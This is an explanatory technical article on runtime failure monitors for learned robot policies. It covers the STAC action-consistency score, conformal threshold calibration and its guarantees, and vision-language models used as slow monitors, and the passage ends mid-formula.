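# Pairing fast statistical failure detectors with vision-language models to monitor robots

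## What a robot failure monitor has to decide, and why two detectors are used

A robot failure monitor is a program that runs alongside a robot and raises an alarm when the robot is failing at its task. Robots that learn from demonstrations need a monitor more than robots that follow hand-written routines do, because a neural network maps their camera images and joint positions to motion, and nobody can list in advance all the ways that mapping will go wrong in an unfamiliar room. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 checks for such robots, from human graders to formal safety proofs. Unlike most of these checks, a runtime monitor must give its verdict while the robot is still moving, because one wrong action can ruin the task or damage the hardware.

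### A box with three lids

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), Agia, Sinha and colleagues tested their monitor, Sentinel, on a simulated task in which two mobile robot arms close a box. The arms have 24 seconds to fold the two small side lids and then the larger back lid.

The *policy* is the learned model that turns the robot's observations into actions. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, from the start to success, failure or the time limit. The policy in this example learned from 50 demonstrations. Each time it runs, it predicts an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions (16 steps here). The robot executes the first four steps, then the policy takes in new observations and predicts another 16, so consecutive chunks overlap by 12 steps. At five steps per second, a chunk covers 3.2 seconds and a new one arrives every 0.8 seconds.

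Two rollouts can both end with the box open but fail in different ways. In the first, the policy sends the arms around the left of a lid in one action chunk, around the right in the next, and then left again, so the arms jitter until they knock into the box. This is an *erratic failure*, in which the planned actions keep changing inconsistently from one moment to the next. In the second, the arms move smoothly to the back lid, fold it first, and stop while the side lids are still open. This is a *task-progress failure*, in which the policy acts consistently but does not accomplish the task.

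A statistic that takes little compute can catch the jitter, because the policy's own output shows that overlapping chunks disagree. It can't catch the failure in the second rollout, where every chunk agrees with the one before it. Detecting that failure requires a description of the task, including that the side lids come first, and some ability to interpret images. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text, can check the images against the task description, but it takes seconds, while the statistic takes milliseconds.

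The argument for using two detectors is that their speeds suit the two kinds of failure. Agia and colleagues argue that erratic behaviour is urgent because it leads to collisions and to states from which the robot is hard to reset, whereas detection can usually take a few seconds when a robot is steadily doing the wrong thing. Agia's 2026 Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, keeps the same division.

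The match is an assumption, and some cases fit it poorly. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that the commanded action and the resulting motion can differ in cable-driven surgical instruments, so the tool may drift even when the plan is coherent. By the definition above, that is a task-progress failure, yet few surgeons would want to leave it to the slow detector. Agia and colleagues also acknowledge that their two categories may not cover every failure.

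### What the monitor returns, and how to score it

The monitor is a function f(τₜ) → {ok, failure}. Its input τₜ is all observations and actions from the start of the rollout up to time t. Its output predicts whether the policy, if it keeps running until the time limit, will fail to complete the task.

Each rollout is labeled a success or failure by how it ends. If the box is still open when time runs out, the whole rollout is a failure, and nobody has to mark when things went wrong. But this means an alarm at second two counts as a correct detection even if nothing goes wrong until second fifteen. Huang and colleagues recorded when each failure began and gave credit only for alarms at or after that moment, so their detection rates are not directly comparable with those of studies that label only the outcome.

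Four measures recur in this literature, all of them counted per rollout:

- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm at any time. It equals one minus the true negative rate.
- The *miss rate* is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor never raises an alarm, or one minus the true positive rate.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, and 0.5 is chance.
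- *Detection time* is the moment of the first alarm in a failed rollout that the monitor catches, either in seconds or as a fraction of the longest rollout.

Plain accuracy is misleading when successes and failures are unequal in number. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark in which the policy succeeded in only 20% of its rollouts. A monitor that always returns "failure" would be 80% accurate on that benchmark, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

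Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a monitor can get a perfect detection time by flagging every rollout at the first step, while one that waits until the last step can be highly accurate but too late to help. They therefore proposed timestep-wise accuracy, which combines accuracy and detection time. It works like balanced accuracy, except that a caught failure scores 1 − DT instead of 1, where DT is the detection time as a fraction of the rollout, so a failure caught halfway through scores 0.5.

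Why should a single alarm, at any moment, condemn a whole successful rollout? Because the alarm has consequences. In Agia and colleagues' design the robot stops, so one false alarm at second nine spoils an attempt that would have succeeded, however quiet the monitor was before. Error rates per check therefore say little about error rates per rollout. The box-closing policy runs about 30 times in 24 seconds. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks were independent, 79% of successful rollouts would contain at least one. (Real scores are correlated from one moment to the next, so the true figure would be lower, but nowhere near 5% unless the correlation were extreme.)

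### Setting the threshold

The fast detector scores how suspicious the robot's behaviour looks and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Most of the work covered here sets that threshold with *conformal prediction*, which uses only the ranks of past scores and needs no assumption about how they are distributed.

It starts from a *calibration set*, which for this purpose consists of M successful rollouts held out from everything else. For each rollout, keep one number: the highest score it ever reached. An alarm sounds at some point in a rollout exactly when that peak exceeds the threshold, so the awkward question about "any moment" becomes a simple question about one number per rollout. Sort the M peaks from smallest to largest, pick a target false-alarm rate δ, and take as the threshold the peak with rank

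k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The bound follows from ranking the peak of a new successful rollout among the M old peaks. If the new rollout comes from the same source as the old ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places. The rollout sets off an alarm only if its peak is above the k-th old peak, which happens with probability at most (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1). The choice of k keeps this probability at or below δ.

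With M = 50 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest peak. A new success then triggers an alarm with probability at most 2/51, or 3.9%. With M = 10, the formula gives 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which rounds up to 11, but there are only ten peaks. Only an infinite threshold would guarantee the 5% target, and the monitor would then never raise an alarm. The best finite threshold is the largest of the ten peaks, which guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most 1/11, or 9.1%. In general, the lowest false-alarm probability a finite threshold can guarantee is 1/(M + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19 calibration rollouts and a 1% target needs at least 99.

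This matters in practice because successful rollouts on a real robot are slow to collect. Huang and colleagues used 19 per task, the minimum for a 5% guarantee, so their threshold is the largest calibration peak. Agia and colleagues used 50 for each simulated task but only ten for their real robot, which pushes a chair under a table. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile in both settings, but by their own theorem, ten rollouts are too few for the 5% guarantee to hold on the chair task.

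Others drop the "+1" and take the ordinary percentile. In their 2026 paper, Römer and colleagues set thresholds at the 0.9-quantile of the peaks, with ten calibration rollouts per real-world task. If that means the ninth smallest of ten, the guaranteed level is 2/11, or 18%, rather than the 10% a reader might expect. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes another failure detector with an uncorrected quantile, acknowledges that the resulting level is approximate.

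A worse shortcut is to compute a separate percentile threshold for each moment, since scores often drift during a rollout. Römer and colleagues tried this in their 2025 study and note that the guarantee for whole rollouts then no longer applies. Averaged over targets between 1% and 10%, their detector, which combines two fast scores, flagged 35% of successful test rollouts with separate thresholds and 13% with one constant threshold. Even the 13% exceeds every target, though the test rollouts included altered conditions that the guarantee does not cover.

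### What the guarantee assumes

The proof depends on the claim "equally likely to land in any place", which holds if the old and new rollouts are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling all 51 leaves their joint probability unchanged. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that this is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution, though independent draws are the usual way to get it. Successive moments within a rollout are not exchangeable, which is one more reason to calibrate on whole rollouts.

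A box of a new size, a retrained policy, or the choice of calibration data can break the condition. To save effort, Agia and colleagues tried calibrating on the demonstrations that the policy had learned from instead of on the policy's own rollouts, and false alarms rose significantly. In Huang and colleagues' work, by contrast, a threshold from the demonstrations would probably have been too lax, because the median peak was 2% to 8% lower in successful policy rollouts than in expert demonstrations.

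The box-closing experiments also breach the guarantee's conditions, though more subtly. Agia and colleagues removed by hand the calibration rollouts in which the policy succeeded in an unacceptable way, for instance with jitter. This was reasonable, because a monitor calibrated on rollouts that damage the lids would accept damaged lids as normal. But the guarantee then covers only new successes that would pass the same inspection, while the false-alarm rate is computed over every rollout that ends with the box closed.

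Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. Someone who deploys a robot has only one calibration set, which may give a higher error rate than the average. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that the true error rate varies between calibration draws and is fixed once calibration is over. For independent rollouts with continuous scores, the share of new successes that stay below the threshold follows a Beta(k, M + 1 − k) distribution, and *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses that the conformal guarantee controls only its mean. The last column below is calculated from that distribution.

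| Calibration rollouts | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | largest peak | 9.1% | 35% |
| 19 | largest peak | 5.0% | 14% |
| 50 | 49th smallest peak | 3.9% | 3% |

A team with 19 rollouts and a valid 5% guarantee still has about a one-in-seven chance of getting a monitor that interrupts more than a tenth of successful rollouts.

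This procedure does not limit the miss rate, because the calibration set contains only successes. The infinite threshold from the ten-rollout case, for example, satisfies the false-alarm bound but catches no failures. Guaranteeing a limit on misses would require calibrating on failed rollouts, which are dangerous to produce and hard to collect in all their variety. Miss rates in this field are therefore measured on particular test sets rather than guaranteed.

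### Two ways to connect the detectors

The fast detector and the VLM can run in parallel, with the robot stopping if either raises an alarm. Sentinel uses this *OR rule*, under which the second detector can only add alarms. Alternatively, the fast detector can run alone until it flags something, and the VLM then looks at the scene and confirms or dismisses the flag. This is the *AND rule*, because an alarm requires both detectors, so the second can only remove alarms. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses the AND rule to deal with *benign anomalies*, which are unusual things in the scene that do not endanger the task, such as a person walking past in the background. Its fast detector compares camera images with stored demonstrations, so it can flag both benign anomalies and failures such as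 a spilled cup, and the VLM has to tell them apart.

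## The fast tier: scoring whether the robot's planned actions stay consistent

Sentinel's fast tier is a score that Agia and colleagues call STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). Each time the policy predicts a new action chunk, STAC compares it with the previous chunk over the time steps they share. For the box-closing robot, it compares steps 5 to 16 of the old chunk with steps 1 to 12 of the new one, which cover 2.4 seconds of planned motion.

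A policy planning 16 steps ahead implicitly forecasts where the arms and the lids will be four steps from now. If the forecast is right, the new plan should continue the old one. If the box is a size the policy never trained on, the forecast may be wrong, and the new plan then departs from the old one. Agia and colleagues present the link between such departures and later failure as a hypothesis, so it depends on their experiments for support.

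### Why comparing two single plans fails

The policies in these experiments are diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an action chunk remains. The same observation can therefore produce a different chunk each time. If the arms could go around a lid on either side, and the demonstrations were evenly split between the two, a policy that is working properly might sample "left" at one moment and "right" at the next by chance. The two chunks would look contradictory even though the policy's distribution over plans had hardly changed.

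STAC therefore samples a whole batch of chunks at each step and measures the distance between the old batch and the new one. The main distance that Agia and colleagues use is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)], where k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/β).

x and x′ are overlapping segments from the old batch, y and y′ are segments from the new batch, and E is the average over pairs. The kernel k turns the distance between two planned motions into a similarity, which is 1 for identical motions and close to 0 for very different ones. The bandwidth β sets how far apart two motions must be before they count as different. The first term is the average similarity within the old batch, the second is the average similarity within the new batch, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the two batches.

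In the lid example, suppose two plans have similarity 1 if they are on the same side and 0 if they are on opposite sides.

- If both batches are half left and half right, D = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2(0.5) = 0. Chance differences between individual samples no longer matter.
- If the old batch is all left and the new one is all right, D = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, the largest possible value.
- If the old batch is evenly split and the new one is all left, D = 0.5 + 1 − 2(0.5) = 0.5.

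The last case happens in perfectly good rollouts, at the moment when the robot commits to one side, so the threshold has to leave room for it. The first case reveals a blind spot. A policy that stayed evenly split at every step could send the arms left, then right, then left again, and D would remain zero throughout. (An exactly even split is unlikely to survive once the arms start moving. Still, D measures change in the policy's distribution, which isn't quite the same thing as jitter in the executed motion.)

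Agia and colleagues also tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They estimated each batch's probability density by placing a small Gaussian bump on every sample, then averaged the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities.

To check whether the batches were worth using, they built a simpler score that measures the distance from the chunk the robot was already executing to the nearest of the new samples. With this score, 97% of successful rollouts on boxes of familiar sizes passed without an alarm. On boxes of unfamiliar sizes only 27% did, compared with 93% for STAC with MMD.

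### Adding up the distances

A single distance does not trigger the alarm. STAC keeps a running sum,

ηₜ = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ,

where j is the number of comparisons made by time t, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold γ. Agia and colleagues give two reasons for summing: the total picks up a policy that is slightly more inconsistent than usual all the way through, and it picks up one that is inconsistent more often than usual.

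The following invented example has five comparisons, 0.8 seconds apart, and a threshold of 0.60.

| Rollout | Distances | Running sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, commits to one side early | 0.05, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | none |
| Strong jitter | 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.65, 0.85, 1.20 | third comparison, 2.4 s |
| Mild jitter | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 | fifth comparison, 4.0 s |
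| Smoothly folds the wrong lid first | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16, 0.20 | none |

Summing the distances can detect the mild jitter when checking them individually would not. Each of its distances is below the 0.20 in the successful rollout, so any threshold on individual distances high enough to pass the successful rollout would miss the jitter.

Summing has a drawback too, because a sum also grows with time. If successful rollouts end after five comparisons and the wrong-lid rollout continues, adding 0.04 per comparison, it crosses the threshold at the 16th comparison, 12.8 seconds in, without having done anything erratic. The alarm would be correct, but only because failures last longer. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a different fast detector, describes this problem in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The simulator stops a rollout on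 success and lets failures run to the time limit, so a detector that only counts elapsed time is perfect. *SAFE* removes this advantage by scoring all rollouts of a LIBERO task at the same elapsed time.

### The guarantee and its proof

Agia and colleagues prove a limit on STAC's false alarm rate in Proposition 1. If the M calibration rollouts and a new rollout are all successes drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability that the running sum ever exceeds γ during the new rollout is at most δ.

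The proof is short:

1. A statistical distance is never negative, so the running sum never goes down, and its final value is also its highest.
2. The sum therefore exceeds γ at some moment exactly when its final value exceeds γ.
3. The final value is one number per rollout. The M calibration values and the new one are independent draws from one distribution, so a conformal quantile of the M values bounds the chance that the new one is larger.

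In step 3, the main text of the paper sets γ at the 1 − δ quantile of the final sums, but the proof in Appendix D requires the slightly higher quantile given by the "+1" correction. With 50 rollouts and δ = 0.05, that is the 98th percentile, while the experiments used the 95th. If the 95th percentile means the 48th smallest of the 50 sums, the guaranteed upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 3/51, or 5.9%. If the software interpolated between the 47th and 48th, as common statistical libraries do by default, the bound is 4/51, or 7.8%. For the chair task, which had too few rollouts (ten) for a 5% guarantee even with the correction, the same two readings give bounds of 9.1% and 18%. This doesn't make STAC a bad detector, but the proposition's 5% guarantee doesn't apply to these experiments.

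Step 1 has a subtler gap, because a KL divergence estimated from samples can be negative. True distances cannot, nor can the MMD formula when the averages run over all pairs in a batch, including each sample paired with itself. For example, with two old samples at −1 and 1, two new samples both at 0, and Gaussian bumps exp(−d²/10), where d is the distance from the sample, the KL estimate averaged over the old samples is about −0.08. A running sum of such estimates can fall, so its final value can be lower than an earlier peak that would have set off the alarm. The chair experiment used a KL version. Calibrating on the highest value that the running sum reached in each rollout fixes the problem with no extra work, and the proof then no longer needs step 1.

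Agia and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms from demonstration-based thresholds to covariate shift, in which a policy's small errors carry it into states that the demonstrations never visited, where its predictions get worse. Even successful rollouts therefore look inconsistent compared with demonstrations.

### How well STAC works alone

Agia and colleagues created failures by changing the size or position of objects beyond anything in the demonstrations. In one simulated task, PushT, the robot must push a flat T-shaped block onto a target outline. The policy can do this in many ways, which makes the task a hard test for a consistency score. STAC was the only method tested that exceeded 90% balanced accuracy on this task. The variance of the policy's sampled actions, an alternative that takes little compute, did poorly because successful rollouts can also have high variance.

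PushT also shows that the two kinds of failure can overlap. The policy tended to fail by leaving the block over the target in the wrong orientation. This sounds like a task-progress failure, but the planned actions were evidently inconsistent enough for STAC to detect it.

The other results are below. The simulated tests use MMD and the chair test uses KL.

| Test | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
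|---|---|---|
| Closing the box, mainly erratic failures | 99% | 94% |
| Closing the box, mainly task-progress failures | 65% | 97% |
| Covering an object with a cloth | 12% | 93% |
| Pushing a real chair under a table | 80% | 90% |

The first row shows STAC at its best. Its results on boxes of unfamiliar size are perhaps more impressive than the 99%. When the policy succeeded with these boxes, detectors that measure how unusual the camera images or point clouds look flagged every success, whereas STAC let 93% of them pass, even though its guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar boxes. A score based on how well the diffusion policy removes noise that the experimenters add to its own sampled actions also did well. It reached 94% accuracy, against 96% for STAC, and handled the unfamiliar boxes equally well.

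A score that takes little compute can still raise an alarm late. On the unfamiliar boxes, STAC's first alarm came on average 14.7 seconds into a 24-second task. Without labels for when each failure began, we can't tell how much of that time was detection delay and how much was the policy behaving normally before it failed.

In the cloth task, two arms drape a cloth over a box. When the box sat outside its usual area, the policy carried the cloth smoothly towards it and let go too soon. Successive plans agreed with one another, so STAC had little to detect and missed 88% of the failures. The missed failures ran to the time limit without crossing the threshold, which suggests that elapsed time did not inflate the score much on this task. The chair results come from only ten failures and ten successes, so each rollout changes a rate by ten percentage points.

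The score also depends on how often the policy replans. On PushT, STAC caught 95% of failures when the robot executed eight steps between predictions, 78% with four steps and 61% with two. So little changes in two steps that the old and new distributions are nearly the same, even in a failing rollout. A team that made its robot replan more often, which might well improve it otherwise, could weaken its monitor without noticing.

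### The price of sampling

STAC has to sample 32 action chunks at every prediction for the box and cloth tasks, and 256 for the PushT and chair tasks, where the policy has more distinct ways to act. For small diffusion policies, a graphics processor can generate these samples in parallel, and Agia and colleagues call the overhead negligible.

That is less true of vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies built from pretrained VLMs so that one network can follow many instructions. In the *SAFE* experiments, generating ten chunks instead of one slowed the VLA π0 by a factor of 1.52 and the related π0-FAST by 2.21. *SAFE* therefore tested STAC on VLAs only in simulation, with ten samples, and added a version that compares one sampled chunk per prediction.

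The area under the ROC curve measures how well each score separates failures from successes. It is the chance that a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one, so guessing gets 50%. On tasks held out from training, STAC with ten samples scored 85% for π0-FAST on LIBERO, the best result of any method there, but only 48% for π0 on the same tasks. Averaged over three combinations of policy and benchmark, ten-sample STAC scored 65% and the single-sample version 74%.

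This result is somewhat at odds with the argument for comparing distributions. Ten samples may be too few to estimate a distribution over long action sequences, in which case a noisy MMD could be worse than a plain difference. Or these VLAs may switch between alternative plans less than the PushT policy does. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and the results varied a lot with which tasks were held out. On a real robot, the single-sample version scored 38% on held-out tasks, which is below chance.

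Park, Li and colleagues (2026) also gave STAC ten samples in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. Its balanced accuracy on held-out tasks was 0.62 for OpenVLA, 0.49 for π0 and 0.59 for π0.5, a successor to π0. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time and has no overlapping chunks, so they compared adjacent actions instead. Both groups tested across many tasks at once, which is harder than calibrating for a single task, as Agia and colleagues did. Even so, STAC may not reach the 90%-plus accuracy of the original experiments when it monitors a large policy.

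### What newer fast scores read

Most fast detectors since 2025 avoid repeated sampling. *ActProbe* (2026) is the most similar to STAC. It uses the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of consecutive chunks, along with the overall magnitude of the current chunk, and needs no extra samples or access to the policy's internals. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes FAIL-Detect as learning what normal data look like from successful rollouts and flagging departures using a threshold that varies over time. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) and FIPER, the 2025 detector of Römer and colleagues, each combine two fast scores.

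SAFE instead reads the policy's hidden states, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. It feeds the final layer's hidden states into a small network that returns a failure score in under a millisecond. Unlike STAC, SAFE must be trained on failed rollouts as well as successful ones. It averaged 78% area under the curve on held-out simulated tasks, compared with 74% for the best alternative. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends the method to conditions that differ from those in training.

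Park and colleagues object that SAFE treats every moment of a failed rollout as a failure, although a robot may grasp a carrot perfectly and only then miss the bowl. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, also learns only from each rollout's outcome, but its training requires only that the highest score in a failed rollout exceed the highest score in a successful one, and that scores be higher on average after their sharpest jump than before it. It takes about a millisecond per step. On the held-out tasks where STAC reached 0.62, 0.49 and 0.59, Hide-and-Seek reached 0.83, 0.89 and 0.71. The comparison favors Hide-and-Seek because it trains on failures and STAC does not, but the results give a team that already has failed rollouts a good reason to use them.

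*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests whether a fast score based on hidden states can also show the operator what kind of failure is under way. On a real robot, versions of its classifier identified the right kind 54% to 57% of the time in settings seen during training. In unseen settings, they were right 13% to 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

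Wan and colleagues point out that all these scores measure whether behaviour looks reliable or familiar to the policy, so they can miss a failure that looks familiar. STAC, for example, can miss the cloth landing short of the box. Training a score on outcomes ties it more closely to success, but only through patterns that past failures shared. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step, before the robot had done much, so in those rollouts it must have been detecting unpromising starting scenes. On 13 more varied tasks with a real robot, where failures had less in common, SAFE's area under the curve on held-out tasks was 64%.

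## The slow tier: asking a vision-language model whether the task is progressing

Sentinel's slow tier is an off-the-shelf commercial vision-language model, which Agia and colleagues did not train on robot failures. They focused on what to send the model and how to ask it to reply. Newer monitors rely on training instead, and some return a number rather than a word.

### One query

Suppose the box-closing robot is 11 seconds into its 24. The monitor sends the VLM frames from the whole rollout so far, at about one per second, so roughly a dozen images. The accompanying text casts the model as the robot's runtime monitor, describes the task, and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. It then asks for a reply in four steps:

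1. Write questions whose answers would fully describe how the robot and the relevant objects have moved. (For the box, one might be "Has the left side lid moved since the first frame?")
2. Answer them in fine visual detail.
3. Use the answers and the elapsed time to assess whether the robot can still finish.
4. Return "ok" or "failure".

The monitor acts only on the last step. The first three make the model write out its reasoning before it commits to a verdict.

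The VLM's output depends heavily on the task description. For the box-closing task, the description specifies that the arms push up both side lids at the same time and then fold the back lid, without gripping any of them. If the description were only "close the box", the VLM would have no basis for flagging an error when the arms fold the back lid first.

Agia and colleagues found that the model described the videos more accurately when it wrote its own questions than when the researchers supplied them. That advantage may not carry over to other settings. In *Guardian*, which introduces a failure detector of the same name, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with and without Sentinel's prompt on three sets of robot recordings. With the prompt, its accuracy at judging executed actions stayed at 80% on one set but fell from 77% to 76% on another and from 79% to 66% on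 the third. They suggest that the prompt constrains the model's reasoning. The prompt may also fit these tests poorly, because much of it is about judging unfinished actions and the recordings show finished ones.

### Why the model needs the time

A slow robot that has folded one side lid and is moving towards the other can look much like a robot that has stalled. The elapsed time helps to tell them apart. If one lid took six seconds and 13 seconds remain, the robot may well finish, so the right verdict is "ok". The verdict should be "failure" if the scene looks the same at second 23.

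Agia and colleagues also tell the model that the robot moves slowly, and that it should avoid answering "failure" unless the robot is unlikely to finish in time. The task is unfinished for most of a successful rollout, so a VLM that treated an unfinished task as a failure would stop nearly every attempt.

They queried the VLM twice per rollout, although it could have run as often as the fast tier. Little may change in the scene between frequent queries, each call to a commercial model costs money, and they assume that task-progress failures don't need to be caught immediately. Fewer queries also mean fewer chances of a false alarm. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, as in the earlier example, two queries would raise at least one in about 10% of successful rollouts instead of 79%.

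The slow tier raises its alarm late. The published detection times are consistent with queries at 11.2 and 23.2 seconds into the 24-second box task. On unfamiliar boxes where the policy mainly made task-progress failures, GPT-4o's average detection time was 22.0 seconds, which implies that about nine in ten of its detections came from the second query, 0.8 seconds before the time limit. In the cloth task, the final version of the monitor made all its detections at the last query. The reply then takes several more seconds. So in these experiments the slow tier mostly judged attempts that were nearly over, and we have little evidence of how well it recognises a task-progress failure halfway through.

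### One image or the whole video

Agia and colleagues compared three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model judged the same rollouts from the latest frame alone and from the video so far. The box results below come from the tests where most failures were erratic.

| Task and model | Failures caught, image | Successes passed, image | Failures caught, video | Successes passed, video |
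|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 77% | 91% |
| Box, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 100% | 55% |
| Box, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 7% | 55% | 35% |
| Cloth, GPT-4o | 100% | 7% | 100% | 5% |
| Cloth, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Cloth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 82% | 79% | 84% |

Given only single images of the box, GPT-4o and Gemini flagged every rollout as a failure, including the successful ones. Because they hadn't seen the lids open, they couldn't identify the lids in the final frame or tell that they were now closed. In one published reply, the model noted that the lids were not visible, inferred that the robot had not folded them, and concluded "failure" because time was up. The elapsed time is included to prevent hasty verdicts, but here it led the model to report a failure when it couldn't tell whether the lids were folded. Agia and colleagues added detailed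 questions about the lids, with almost no effect.

They conclude that a VLM has to reason over video, but their cloth results suggest that video adds less when the last frame shows the outcome. Claude did nearly as well on the cloth task from one image as from the video. A cloth lying over a box is visible in the last frame, whereas a closed white lid on a white box is hard to recognise unless you saw it open.

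The ranking of the models also reversed between tasks. GPT-4o was the best of the three on the box and close to useless on the cloth, where it answered "failure" almost every time. Claude was the only usable model on the cloth, but it often mistook closed lids for open ones in the box videos, and its balanced accuracy there was 0.45, worse than guessing. Agia and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that a model may give too much weight to the last few frames of the box videos, which run to 20 or 30 frames. The other is that one model's training data may have included more images that resemble this simulator's. The second seems more likely, because video length can't explain why GPT-4o did worse on the shorter cloth task. The real chair task also gives it some support, since GPT-4o caught nine of ten failures and passed all ten successes on ordinary camera footage.

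These scores don't indicate what current models can do. But a team that chose a VLM based on its results on one task could have picked the worst model for its next task, and could only have found out by testing on footage of the new task.

### Voting over three prompts

For the cloth task, Agia and colleagues added *prompt ensembling*, which meant asking Claude the same question with three prompts and taking the majority verdict. One was the basic prompt, another added a video of a successful rollout, and the third added images of the scene at the end of successful rollouts, so the method needs no examples of failure.

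The published percentages fit a test set of 34 failures and 44 successes, which gives the counts below.

| Prompt | Failures caught | Missed | Successes passed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 79% | 7 | 84% | 7 |
| With success video | 94% | 2 | 77% | 10 |
| With goal images | 76% | 8 | 93% | 3 |
| Majority of the three | 85% | 5 | 93% | 3 |

Compared with the basic prompt, the vote removed four false alarms and two misses. Using the goal images alone would also have removed four false alarms, but the vote caught three more failures than the goal images alone.

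Voting helps when each voter is right more often than not and the voters make different mistakes. If three prompts are right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

For successes, with 0.84, 0.77 and 0.93, this gives 94%, close to the observed 93%. For failures, with 0.79, 0.94 and 0.76, it gives 93%, well above the observed 85%. The vote misses a failure only if at least two prompts miss it. Independent errors would lead us to expect two or three such failures, and there were five. The success-video prompt missed only two failures in total, so the other two prompts must have missed at least three of the five together. (With so few rollouts, chance alone would produce five or more about one time in ten.)

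The prompts are likely to share errors, because the same model processes the same frames each time. If the rendering makes a cloth beside the box look like it is on top, a third prompt will probably repeat the mistake. When all three prompts make the same errors, the vote is only as accurate as one prompt.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when each vote is usually wrong. Claude passed 35% of successful box rollouts. A majority vote of three independent votes at that rate would pass only 28%, and would take three times as many queries.

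### Training a VLM to detect failures

Since 2025 several groups have fine-tuned smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to do this job. The training requires examples of failure, but robot datasets consist mostly of successes. A common solution is to keep the video of a success and change the instruction. A recording of a robot lifting a red block becomes an example of failure when paired with the instruction "lift the blue block".

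Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, trained their detector entirely on pairs of this kind. Pacaud and colleagues used them too, and also replaced the "after" image with the "before" image, so that the robot seems to have achieved nothing. In simulation, they could also make the gripper stay open or close beside the object. Changing the instruction is easy, but the robot in the video still moves competently, so these examples include no fumbled grasps. That may be one reason why fine-tuned detectors scored below every general-purpose VLM tested in *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) except the smallest.

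Guardian checks a robot after each subtask. It takes the overall task, the subtask just attempted, and images from one or more cameras before and after the attempt, then writes out its reasoning and returns a verdict. It can also check a plan before the robot moves, using the first image and the list of subtasks. In the box example, it could reject a plan that folds the back lid first. But this requires a robot that works from an explicit plan, and the diffusion policy in Sentinel's tests had none.

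Two of Guardian's design choices affected its accuracy. Pacaud and colleagues encoded each camera image separately, which gave 83% accuracy on executed subtasks, against 74% when they tiled the images into one picture. They also varied the use of written reasoning. A version trained without reasoning scored 80% on executed subtasks and answered in 0.68 seconds, while one that always wrote out its reasoning scored 83% but took 4.3 seconds. A third version, trained on reasoning but answering directly, kept the short response time and scored 81%. On plans, it scored 83%, against 84% for the version that wrote out its reasoning.

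When Guardian reports a failure, the robot replans or tries again, up to three times. On a real robot putting food in a box, this raised the number of successes from 15 to 18 out of 20. When the same VLM did the checking without fine-tuning, the robot succeeded 12 times, fewer than with no monitor.

*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARMOR, a model that takes a video and returns a verdict and a free-text explanation. A small classification head gives the verdict as a probability of failure, and the ordinary language output gives the explanation. Because these parts are separate, Qi and colleagues can train the model on many recordings labeled only "success" or "failure", which are easy to get from system logs, and on a much smaller number with written explanations.

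ARMOR then revises its own answer. In each round it receives the video again along with its previous verdict and explanation, and produces new ones. Several such chains run in parallel, and ARMOR keeps the answer with the lowest *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For a verdict with failure probability p, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

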